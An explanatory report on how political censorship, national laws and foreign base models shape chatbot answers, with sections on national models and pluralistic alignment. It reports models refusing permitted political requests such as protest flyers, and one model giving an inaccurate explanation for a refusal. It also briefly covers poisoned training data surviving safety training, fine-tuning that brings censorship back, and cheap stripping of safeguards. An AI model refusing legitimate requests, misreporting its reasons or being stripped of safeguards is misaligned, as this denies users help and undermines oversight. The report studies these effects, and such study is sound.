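The comparison is flawed because most of the claims about China are accusations, while a fact about the Olympics is not. A model may hesitate over an accusation against any government, which may be why OpenAI's models dropped by 12 to 18 points. True claims critical of another country would have been a better control. Still, that hesitation can hardly explain the drops of 55 to 78 points at DeepSeek and Moonshot.

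GLM 5.2, made by Z.ai, behaved like a Western model. Z.ai's ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models in Pan and Xu's test. Z.ai is subject to the same Chinese rules as DeepSeek, so the rules alone do not determine what a model does abroad. The Interim Measures only cover services for the public in mainland China, and Quelle and colleagues reached the models through an American service. Z.ai might restrict its domestic chatbot but not its foreign one. Quelle and colleagues did not test the domestic version, so their results can't show whether it does.

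*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) also found a division between Chinese models aimed at domestic users and those aimed at international users, based on ratings of how favorably 19 models from several regions described 3,991 political figures. A sample with only one or two Chinese models could therefore misrepresent the rest. Even models from the same company can differ, as DeepSeek's two V4 models do.

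### Western chatbots and other countries' speech laws

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether models from several countries reflect speech restrictions that don't apply to their users. Meta funds the board and makes Llama, one of the models tested, but had no role in the research, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*.

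In March 2026 the board sent requests in English to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The requests concerned leaders and institutions in ten places. Five actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The board asked for protest flyers, satirical limericks, yes-or-no opinions and material about violence. It repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 answers. It sent the requests from Australia through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, with their additional content filters switched off.

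The models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. There was no such gap for opinion requests, which they refused 41% of the time for both groups, or for requests involving violence, which they refused more than 90% of the time for every place. Only some of the models showed the gap for flyers and limericks.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
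|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The two Gemini models, both made by Google, received the same requests. One refused 30% of those about restrictive places and the other refused none, so foreign laws don't force an American company to refuse.

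The refusals also match local laws only loosely. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting its president, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced every flyer the board requested against Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Taiwan allows criticism of its leaders, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and only 7.5% of those about the other permissive places. The report's Taiwan figures conflict with its overall rates for the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models, but not for Claude Sonnet. No Taiwanese law can explain these refusals, so the model may associate Taiwan with controversy because of China's claim to it.

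The models' own explanations do little to show why they refused. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes cited laws against insulting the monarch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make a flyer against Erdoğan with the explanation that it makes none about any political figure in any country, but it made all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A model generates these explanations in the same way as the rest of its text, so they may not describe what caused the refusal.

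The Oversight Board suggests three possible causes: biases in the training data, the combined effect of different training methods, and deliberate restrictions. It warns that models may be applying repressive speech rules to people outside the countries that impose them. The requests don't test this well, because they didn't specify where the user was. The flyer request said only that there was a protest in, for example, Thailand, and a model reached in this way normally has no information about the user's location. It could reasonably have treated the user as someone in Bangkok who might be arrested. When models advised against protesting in a restrictive country, they often cited danger to the user rather than support for its government. Stating that the user was in Brisbane would have shown whether this concern explains the refusals. Whatever the cause, an exile in Australia who wants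 to criticize the Thai king gets less help than someone who wants to criticize the British king.

### Which explanations the evidence can separate

These results could be explained by a legal duty, a company's own caution, the training text, the language of the question, or filters that a provider adds to its service. Several of these may apply at once, since a law can make a company cautious enough to install a filter. The table shows how far each kind of comparison narrows the possibilities.

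| Comparison | Makes less likely | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same request, different country | General caution about politics | Law, caution about one country, training text, filters |
| Sensitive and less sensitive questions | Lack of ability | Law, company caution, training text, filters |
| Same question in two languages | Text in one language as the only cause | Law, company caution, filters |
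| Reasoning and final answer | Ignorance of the subject | Post-training, filters |
| Downloaded model, run without its maker's service | The maker's filters | Law, company caution, training text |

The best evidence that Chinese law changes chatbots' answers comes from the regulator. In a public account of a 2025 enforcement campaign, cited by Pan and Xu, it reported that companies such as 360 had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. The only evidence about timing from the models themselves comes from ChatGLM, whose tested version came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. It refused 10% of the questions, while the later Chinese models refused 32% to 60%. But this is only one model, and its academic origins may also have made it more open. Pan and Xu conclude only that regulation may be an important factor.

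Company caution may explain some refusals. The Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' experiment refused 42% of requests to criticize a government without organizing anyone. When asked to classify requests, three of the four models reliably distinguished these from calls to mobilize, so confusion between the two doesn't explain their refusals. The refusals fit Liu and colleagues' expectation that developers restrict more than the state requires. But the experiment can't distinguish such caution from literal obedience to the law, because Article 4 bans harming the country's image, which a cautious lawyer could apply to almost any criticism. Safety training aimed at other dangers may also make models refuse political requests. Caution explains the American models' refusals better than a legal duty to China does, but nobody outside the companies can see whether it was a deliberate policy.

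In an audit covering many countries, Waight and colleagues found that models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom. That result is a correlation, but their experiment with Llama 2 showed that training on state-scripted text can make a model's answers more pro-government. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives an example from their work in which ChatGPT was asked whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

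State influence on chatbot answers may be greater in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web training data in Uyghur. *TildeOpen LLM* lists the 2023 restrictions on public expression about LGBT rights among the Russian laws that narrow the range of training text.

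Training text is a weaker explanation for refusals. If it were the main cause, Chinese models should refuse far less in English, where the text is more varied. Pan and Xu found that switching languages changed refusal rates much less than switching from a Chinese to a foreign model. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the gap between models from different countries was wider in English.

Researchers can measure the effect of language directly by asking the same model the same question in different languages. The direction of the effect depends on what they count. Questions in Chinese brought more reframing in Yang and colleagues' test and more deflection in Liu and colleagues', but a smaller difference in refusals between requests about China and requests about other places. Language is also not an independent cause. It probably changes which parts of the training text the model draws on,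 and a company may have put more work into restricting one language than another.

A filter is easy to identify only when it returns an error message. Qwen3 Max returned one when Ko asked whether Taiwan is a country. Moonshot's service returned one for 55 of the 200 requests about China that Quelle and colleagues sent to Kimi K3. Even if Kimi had complied with all 55, its compliance rate would have risen only from 24% to about 52%, still far below the 88% it reached on uncontroversial claims. The remaining gap must come from the model itself or from a filter that replaces answers without an error message, which looks the same from outside. By contrast, at least some reframing comes from the model's parameters, because Yang and colleagues found it in models that anyone can download.

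To isolate the effect of a law, researchers would need to compare the same company's models from before and after the law took effect, using models from unaffected countries as a control. It is largely too late to do this for China, because few Chinese chatbots existed before August 2023 and their makers have replaced most of them. It would be easier for Russia, where researchers could record the answers of YandexGPT and GigaChat before March 2027 and repeat the questions after certification begins, although developers who want a certificate may already be adjusting their models.

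## National models and national versions of global chatbots

A government that wants a chatbot suited to its country can fund a model trained from scratch, retrain a foreign open-weight model, or have a global company adapt its product. Switzerland has trained its own model, Singapore has retrained American and Chinese ones, and the United Arab Emirates is reportedly getting a version of ChatGPT. Singapore wanted models that handled the region's languages better, the Swiss developers also cared about copyright and constitutional principles, and only the Emirati project reportedly involves a political line.

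### Switzerland's Apertus

Two Swiss technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the language model Apertus in September 2025 with the national supercomputing center. It has two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., *Apertus*, 2025). Both were trained on 15 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) of text in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the text is not in English. The developers also published their code and the scripts that assemble the training data, so outsiders can examine each step.

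European law influenced the choice of data more than Swiss politics did. The developers left out web pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even where older copies were available, and filtered out personal information. They wanted the model to comply with the data rules in the EU's AI Act, although Switzerland is not in the EU.

For moral and political questions, the developers wrote a Swiss AI Charter with 11 principles. It draws on constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and federalism, but most of its principles are general, like using verified facts, preventing harm and keeping people in control. The developers then asked 163 Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each principle. Excluding neutral answers, an average of 97.3% agreed.

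Such high agreement is weak evidence of distinctively Swiss values, since few people anywhere would object to verified facts. The respondents ranked collective decision-making, perhaps the principle closest to Switzerland's direct democracy, among the less important ones. They also had no part in choosing the principles. The project plans to let other institutions and the public revise the Charter.

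To apply the Charter, the developers collected answers to controversial questions from several models, including an early version of Apertus. Another model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, scored each answer from 1 to 9 for how well it followed the Charter, and the developers trained Apertus toward the high-scoring answers. A Chinese model therefore helped determine how Apertus interprets Swiss principles, even though Apertus was trained from scratch in Switzerland. Hernández-Cano and colleagues checked the scores on answers that Qwen had made progressively worse. This showed that Qwen could recognize a poor answer, but did not test whether it favored one side of a political dispute.

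On a set of questions about Switzerland in five languages, the finished 70-billion-parameter model scored 67.2%. It beat every other fully open model in the comparison but trailed Meta's Llama 3.3 (74.3%), Google's Gemma 3 (71.0%) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (70.0%). A national model can therefore be less accurate about its own country than a foreign one.

Apertus did better on Romansh, the least spoken of Switzerland's four national languages. It scored 44.7 on BLEU when translating standard written Romansh into German, while Llama 3.3 scored 35.6. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Large foreign developers have little commercial reason to work on Romansh, so a national model is probably most useful for languages like this.

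### Singapore's SEA-LION

AI Singapore, the country's national AI program, makes a family of models called SEA-LION, short for Southeast Asian Languages In One Network. It has built recent versions on foreign open-weight models and has changed supplier several times. *OpenSeal* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026) reports that version 3.5 used models from Meta and Google, and version 4 used models from Google and Alibaba. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) presented the Alibaba version as a switch of supplier. AI Singapore used a Qwen model again for *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, but *SEA-LION-v4.8* (September 2026) describes models built on Nemotron 3, from the American chipmaker NVIDIA.

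For version 4.8, AI Singapore first trained NVIDIA's base models further on Southeast Asian text, translated sentence pairs, code and reasoning problems. In post-training, it had the new model generate answers and trained it on token-by-token feedback from a much larger NVIDIA model. Finally, it merged the result with one of NVIDIA's finished models. AI Singapore chose the languages and the text, but much of the model's general behavior still comes from NVIDIA.

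The table compares the larger version 4.8 model with NVIDIA's original on SEA-HELM, a test suite for Southeast Asian languages. Random guessing would score about zero.

| Language | NVIDIA's original | SEA-LION v4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 4.98 | 31.35 |
| Tamil | 21.83 | 56.35 |
| Vietnamese | 55.31 | 70.36 |
| Thai | 56.61 | 68.66 |
| Malay | 68.66 | 73.25 |
| Filipino | 66.92 | 71.01 |
| Indonesian | 70.78 | 73.10 |
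| Average | 49.30 | 63.44 |

The gains are largest where the original model was weakest. Some of the improvement is in manners and local knowledge as well as grammar. On a test of how to respond to everyday situations in the Philippines, written with native speakers, the larger model's cultural score in Filipino rose from 53 to 72. The smaller model's results were mixed. Its cultural score in Thai was 49, compared with 66 for NVIDIA's newest model of the same size.

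AI Singapore runs the SEA-HELM leaderboard, so it is partly evaluating its own work, although native speakers help write the tests. None of the eight test categories covers political positions. The closest is a safety test of whether a model recognizes culturally inappropriate requests. A high score is good evidence that a model can serve Thai or Tamil speakers, but it doesn't show what the model would tell them about Taiwan or the Thai monarchy.

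### ChatGPT for Estonia and the United Arab Emirates

OpenAI offers governments adapted versions of its models through a program called OpenAI for Countries. It aims for ten projects with countries or regions in the first phase. The mildest documented adaptation is in Estonia, where the company is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students that follows the local curriculum and teaching methods, according to OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). Such a version changes which facts a student sees first and how the chatbot explains them, but it need not change its answers to political questions.

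The Emirati project goes further. OpenAI was working with G42, an AI conglomerate, on a version of ChatGPT for the country's government, according to *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026). It would speak the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. A person who worked on the project said the Emirates hoped the chatbot would express a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

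G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the government's national security adviser. An investment company that G42 backs bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. These ties to the state and to OpenAI's owners may make it harder for OpenAI to refuse the changes G42 is asking for.

Albergotti's account dates from February 2026, when the parties were still working out the details, and its claim about a political line rests on one unnamed person. The account is evidence of what the Emirati side wanted, but not of how a finished chatbot answers. OpenAI planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT in the Emirates and to tell users when local law restricted an answer. Officials could then use one version and everyone else in the country another, and the two could give different answers.

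### What the companies allow to vary

OpenAI published its localization policy on the same day as Albergotti's report. Under the policy, models should use local languages and accents, respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values", within limits taken from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Some of these limits apply to every use of OpenAI's models, and others apply only to its own consumer products.

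| Where the commitment applies | What OpenAI promises |
|---|---|
| Every use, including the country program | No severe harms such as persecution or mass surveillance; no use for targeted exclusion, manipulation or eroding participation in civic life; protection of privacy |
| OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT | Localization may change language or tone but not the "substance or balance of facts"; each answer must disclose anything left out for legal reasons or added; easy access to safety-critical information |

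For legal omissions, the notice must include the type of information removed and the reason, without repeating the information. This is more honest than DeepSeek-R1's silent omissions. But an answer that leaves out every fact a law forbids no longer has the same balance of facts, even with a notice. OpenAI doesn't explain in the policy how it reconciles the two promises.

Tone is also hard to separate from substance. Iran calls the water between it and the Arabian Peninsula the Persian Gulf, while the Emirates call it the Arabian Gulf. A localized chatbot could treat the choice of name as local usage, but Iranians would regard it as a political position. The choice between "protesters" and "rioters" raises the same difficulty and affects more answers.

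A bigger gap is that the promise about the balance of facts might not cover a chatbot that the Emirati government runs for its own staff, because it may not count as an OpenAI consumer product. OpenAI's promise never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose is also limited to products it offers itself, like ChatGPT. The limits that apply everywhere, set out in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), would rule out a chatbot built to manipulate citizens, but would less clearly rule out one that describes the monarchy favorably to civil servants.

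Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lets the model's behavior vary mainly according to the business that deploys it. By default, Claude should give balanced information and use neutral terms on contested political subjects. A business can change that default, for instance to have Claude argue one side for debate practice, but it cannot turn Claude against users' basic interests. A ministry could count as such a business, in which case how much a national version could differ would depend on whether Anthropic regarded a one-sided political line as a legitimate adjustment or as deception of users.

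### The cost of each approach

Training a base model takes far more computing than adapting one. Developers often measure this computing in GPU hours, each equal to one AI chip running for an hour. The figures below come from the developers' published accounts or are calculated from the number of chips and how long they ran.

| Model | Work | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | Main training run, from nothing | about 6,000,000 |
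| SEA-LION v4.8, 120 billion parameters | Retraining and post-training | about 8,700 |
| SEA-LION v3.5, version built on Llama | Retraining and post-training | about 9,200 |
| OpenSeal, 7 billion parameters | Retraining | 1,440 |

Apertus needed almost 700 times as much computing as the larger SEA-LION v4.8 model. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size and design, and AI Singapore changed the number of chips during post-training. The Apertus figure also leaves out failures and downtime. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that repeating the Apertus run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips and use 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

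Only OpenSeal has a published training cost. Nguyen and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore, put it at under $12,000 at commercial cloud rates of about $8 per GPU hour. At that rate, the larger SEA-LION v4.8 model would cost around $70,000 and the main Apertus run around $50 million. A buyer of six million GPU hours would surely pay less per hour, and none of these figures includes salaries, data or failed experiments. Even so, a university department could afford to retrain a model, while training one from scratch takes a national program or a large company.

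OpenSeal was cheap partly because of its data. Nguyen and colleagues started from OLMo 2, an American model trained mainly on English, and compared several mixtures of text for teaching it ten more languages. Pairs of matching sentences in English and a Southeast Asian language worked best. In a small trial model, these pairs roughly doubled the score for translation into those languages, compared with ordinary text in each language. The finished model matched or beat existing Southeast Asian models of similar size on translation and commonsense reasoning. But translated sentences probably teach a model less about Indonesian law or customs than pages that Indonesians wrote for each other.

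Adapting a finished commercial model also avoids the cost of training a base model. Albergotti reports that OpenAI considers retraining its models for each market too expensive and relies on post-training instead. Post-training can adjust a model for a dialect, for example, by making better use of samples already in the original training text.

Computing requirements favor a few shared base models, each adapted for many countries. If twenty countries each trained a model the size of Apertus, they would need about 120 million GPU hours. If one developer trained the base and each country spent 8,700 hours adapting it, the total would be under 6.2 million. The saving recurs with each generation, because a base model that is competitive this year may be outdated the next. AI Singapore has changed base-model suppliers more than once, which suggests that a country can move its adaptation to a new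 base without great expense.

Local developers who build on a shared base model control only a small part of what their models learn. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens, according to TechNode. Alibaba Cloud says the SEA-LION model built on it was trained on over 100 billion additional tokens of Southeast Asian text, or about 0.3% of the original amount.

### What a foreign base passes on

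The most basic feature a national model inherits from its base model is the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. NVIDIA's tokenizer splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. As a result, the model can fit less Khmer text in its context window and needs more computation to process each passage. AI Singapore kept NVIDIA's tokenizer because replacing it would have meant changing parts of the trained model, but concluded that extra training text couldn't fully make up for the tokenizer's inefficiency. A rule about national values would not address this problem, though it may matter more to a Cambodian user than any political setting.

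A national model also inherits what its base model learned from the original training text, including errors and omissions. Few developers of open-weight models publish that text, so a government usually can't inspect it. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment in which harmful material planted in as little as 0.1% of the training data affected a model's behavior even after later safety training. Partly for this reason, they built OpenSeal on a base with published training data, and they consider bases without it risky for government use.

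It also matters which version of a model family a developer starts from. If Qwen2.5's sensitivity on Chinese politics came from post-training, as the results of Haselhorst and colleagues suggest, a developer who starts from the base model could avoid some of the political restrictions of the finished chatbot. But they would also have to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, so many will find the finished version more convenient.

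A model trained on another model's outputs doesn't automatically inherit its political restrictions. *R1dacted* (2025) tested six smaller models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples from R1. The test used 10,030 English prompts that R1 had either refused or answered with a stock reply favorable to China. Each smaller model refused or gave such a reply to at most 0.3% of the prompts. The training examples evidently didn't include most of R1's restrictions.

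However, a few examples are enough to bring the restrictions back. *R1dacted* reports a second experiment that trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new prompts about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores were largely unaffected. Censorship also increased on other Chinese political subjects. A national developer that uses a Chinese model to write training examples could import that model's restrictions in the same way, and ordinary performance tests would not reveal them.

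### Whether retraining removes political limits

The best-known attempt to remove political censorship from a model dates from 2025, when Perplexity, an American AI search company, released retrained versions of DeepSeek's R1 models. It named them R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Perplexity found no remaining political censorship when it tested them on its own fixed set of questions.

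Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested the 70-billion-parameter version with a broader search. Their program prompted the model to list sensitive subjects, used each one to find others, and then checked which ones the model refused to help with. The standard version showed few refusals in line with the Communist Party's positions, but they returned in a compressed version, which stores each parameter less precisely so that the model can run on cheaper hardware.

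One explanation is that retraining had suppressed the old behavior without erasing it, and compression weakened that suppression. Compression may not always have this effect. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes engineers who used another form of compression to remove the parameters most closely tied to R1's censorship. Many users of open-weight models run compressed copies, so a developer should test the exact version that people will use.

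Rager and colleagues also found censorship in DeepSeek's own 70-billion-parameter model, which appears to be one of the six that *R1dacted* found almost free of it. The results may differ because Rager and colleagues searched for whatever the model would refuse, while *R1dacted* reused prompts that had triggered censorship in the full R1. Either result alone would have misled a buyer.

Both studies concern models from early 2025 and mostly count refusals or stock replies. Later Qwen models refused less and more often restated sensitive subjects in the government's terms. Training a model to answer questions it used to refuse wouldn't necessarily correct those restatements, because the model is already answering. Developers would need examples of accurate answers, and on disputed questions a country would have to choose which answers to teach, as it does when it writes a value requirement.

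### American companies and Chinese open-weight models

Private companies also build on foreign models for the same cost reasons, usually without any national purpose. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two committees in the US House of Representatives, published a report on this practice after a seven-month investigation. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report focuses on Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

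Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the models help with about 80,000 guest and host exchanges a day and summarize around 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures can't measure how common such models are.

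In the report's foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee argue that a company using a model also takes on its developers' priorities and assumptions. Anyone can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products. The model's original training and behavior carry over into those products without any disclosure of where it came from. The committ​ee chairs compare this with Huawei and ZTE equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American networks.

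The argument about hidden origins is strong, because a customer of a company that has renamed a Qwen model has no practical way to know which political restrictions might remain. But the claim about behavior is too sweeping. DeepSeek's smaller models lost most of R1's restrictions, and according to the foreword itself, someone could strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese model for a few thousand dollars. If retraining can remove safeguards that cheaply, it can probably remove many political restrictions too, provided the company looks for them.

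Most of the uses in the report also have little to do with politics. A model's summary of a complaint about a broken boiler will not depend on what it would write about Tiananmen. Problems could arise when a routine question touches on politics, for example if a guest asks whether a booking in Taipei requires a Chinese visa. The chairs' fifth finding, that Chinese models may behave differently in ways ordinary evaluations miss, also covers security flaws, which would matter even in software that never discusses politics.

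Dependence on foreign models is the more immediate problem. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take six months. According to the foreword, some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company could keep running its current copy but might not get the next version. The chairs recommend building American open-weight models that can compete on price and performance, and tracking which models are in use. A government that builds its national chatbot on a foreign base model faces the same risk, whether that model is Chinese or American.

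## Pluralistic alignment and state-defined values

Whoever adapts a chatbot for a country has to decide whose opinions its answers should reflect. A government that sets a value requirement makes that decision itself. Pluralistic alignment is the goal of making AI serve people with differing values, and researchers in this area study how a chatbot should represent disagreement among its users.

### Three forms of pluralism

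*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three forms of pluralism. A model with Overton pluralism gives every reasonable answer to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model with steerable pluralism answers faithfully from a perspective someone has chosen for it. A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as the members of a particular population would.

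Suppose a user asks whether state schools should let pupils wear religious clothing. In an invented country, a survey finds these opinions:

| Opinion | Whole country | Religious minority (10% of people) | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban it | 55% | 10% | 60% |
| Allow it | 26% | 80% | 20% |
| Let each school decide | 19% | 10% | 20% |

A chatbot with Overton pluralism would explain all three opinions and the reasons people give for them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum level of support before an answer counts as reasonable. A minimum of 20%, for example, would exclude the opinion that each school should decide. Listing opinions side by side can make a weak one look as well supported as a strong one, so they also suggest stating how much support each has.

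A steerable chatbot would write a secular teacher's case for the ban or a devout parent's case against it, depending on the request. Someone still has to decide which perspectives to exclude, such as those that amount to hate speech. The chatbot may also stereotype the devout parent instead of writing what a real one would say.

If researchers asked a distributionally pluralistic chatbot for a one-line answer 1,000 times, it would say "ban it" about 550 times, "allow it" 260 times and "let each school decide" 190 times. Answering this way is useful for predicting a survey but bad for giving advice, since each user gets one opinion at random. It also requires a reference population, and Sorensen and colleagues ask who that population would be for a general product like ChatGPT.

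If the state approves "ban it" as the only permitted answer, the Overton chatbot loses two opinions that together 45% of the country holds. The steerable chatbot can still write for the teacher but not for the parent. One measure of the distributional chatbot's loss is half the sum of the differences between its percentages and the population's. By this measure, the approved answer is (45 + 26 + 19) / 2 = 45 points from the country as a whole and (90 + 80 + 10) / 2 = 90 points from the religious minority.

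A value requirement need not have this effect. A state could require chatbots to present all three opinions, and the American demand for neutral answers comes close to Overton pluralism on a question like this one. A state could also set only the default answer and let users ask for others.

### What people prefer and what models write

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Meta, compared the answers people prefer with the answers models write. It surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for writing help or travel tips, and chose the best of four answers. Three were written to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one in between. The fourth came from Meta's Llama 3.3.

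Most of the requests concerned two scales from research on world values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from physical and economic security to individual self-expression. For example, a traditional answer to a user struggling with a loss might offer the support of faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time.

In all five countries, participants' choices spread across every combination of these values. The 21 models that answered the same requests in English were almost all secular and focused on self-expression. Only 41% of participants scored at or above the models' lowest scores on both scales. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of four answers from the same model favored tradition, or none favored security.

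The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some leaned toward tradition and security in Hindi. The contrast with people is probably somewhat exaggerated, because participants chose from answers designed to differ, while the models wrote freely. Each participant also saw only about 14 requests on the two scales, so some of the variation between people is due to chance. But chance can't explain why nearly all the models leaned the same way.

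Zhang, Milli and colleagues then found a simple partial remedy, which was to ask a model to write four answers representing diverse values. This raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons for training models on more varied preferences.

### How similar models' values are

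Models from different countries also give similar moral advice. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave five American and five Chinese models 3,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, with possible actions that each expressed a different value. For every pair of models, the correlation between how often they chose each value was at least 0.99, where 1 means an identical pattern. For pairs among 47 people, it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

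All 47 people were born in the United States, so the comparison can't show how far models differ from Chinese or Nigerian people. Each person answered only about 110 questions, which makes the human results noisier. The average of the 47 people correlated with the models at 0.99. The models may therefore have learned something like an average American's priorities, which few Americans share exactly.

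Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries on two surveys of moral values. All 20 models answered more like the American participants than the Chinese ones. This tendency was only slightly weaker in Chinese models, when the questions were in Chinese, or when models were told to answer as a Chinese person. On one of the surveys, for example, both the models and the Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese participants did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable.

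Haslett and colleagues asked about personal morals. They left out questions about political regimes, which the Chinese survey hadn't asked. Their results therefore don't necessarily conflict with the tests in which Chinese models refused political requests about China or answered them in the government's terms. China's requirement seems to have changed what chatbots say about the state far more than what they say about personal matters such as divorce.

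Not all the evidence shows convergence. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) concludes that models reflect the values of their creators, probably because of post-training. But its scores don't divide neatly by country. On individualism in English, Llama scored 0.35, DeepSeek 0.19, GPT 0.15 and Qwen 0.04, so DeepSeek, a Chinese model, scored higher than GPT, an American one.

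The evidence that different models give similar creative answers is also weaker than it first appeared. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as for a metaphor about time. On a scale where 1 means nearly identical, the average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objected that the original study had compared these figures only with answers to unrelated requests. It found that answers to the same request scored above 0.8 in 20% to 32% of cases even when they expressed different ideas. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some similarity remains, but neither study compared it with how similar people's answers would be. Models that give similar creative answers can also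 disagree on questions of value, such as those about religious clothing.

### Protection from foreign defaults

Supporters of national requirements can use this evidence to argue that a few companies already impose values on everyone else. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), three leading models gave more individualist advice on personal dilemmas than survey data from ten countries would suggest. The gap was widest in Nigeria, at 1.85 compared with an average of 0.76. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) found that Claude's values were closest to those of Northern European and English-speaking countries, and often outside the range of all 90 nations in the comparison. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) warns that poorer nations could become "digital colonies" that depend on models unfamiliar with their languages and laws.

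A government that controls access to millions of customers can negotiate with a company in California in a way that an individual Nigerian user can't. National value requirements could therefore increase pluralism worldwide even if each country allowed only one answer, because twenty countries with twenty different answers would offer more variety than one global default.

This is a good reason for a government to want influence over chatbots, but a weaker one for testing them against official values. China has the strictest tests, yet its models answer moral surveys more like Americans. Local training doesn't guarantee a better match either. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) found that regional models could speak a language well without reflecting its speakers' values. Funding local text and local evaluators addresses this problem more directly than a list of forbidden answers. However, *The Commodification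 of AI Sovereignty* (2026) warns that talk of preserving cultures can also hide the exploitation of data labelers.

A government can also misjudge its own people. In the ten-country audit, Japan was the only country where the models gave more traditional advice than survey answers supported, apparently because they had learned an outdated stereotype. Officials who define a nation by its traditional values could easily make the same mistake.

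### One view for a divided country

Opponents argue that a national requirement replaces the opinions of millions of people with one. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) grouped about 95,000 people from an international survey into five types by their values, and found that countries differed mainly in their mix of these types. Haslett and colleagues found that, on one of their surveys, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. A single "Chinese" or "American" answer would therefore be wrong for many people in either country.

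The same study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues also supports the other side. It compared these people with 106 models, and most of the models were further from even the closest country than any two countries were from each other. Removing a national requirement would leave users with the models' narrow set of values rather than the variety of opinion in their country.

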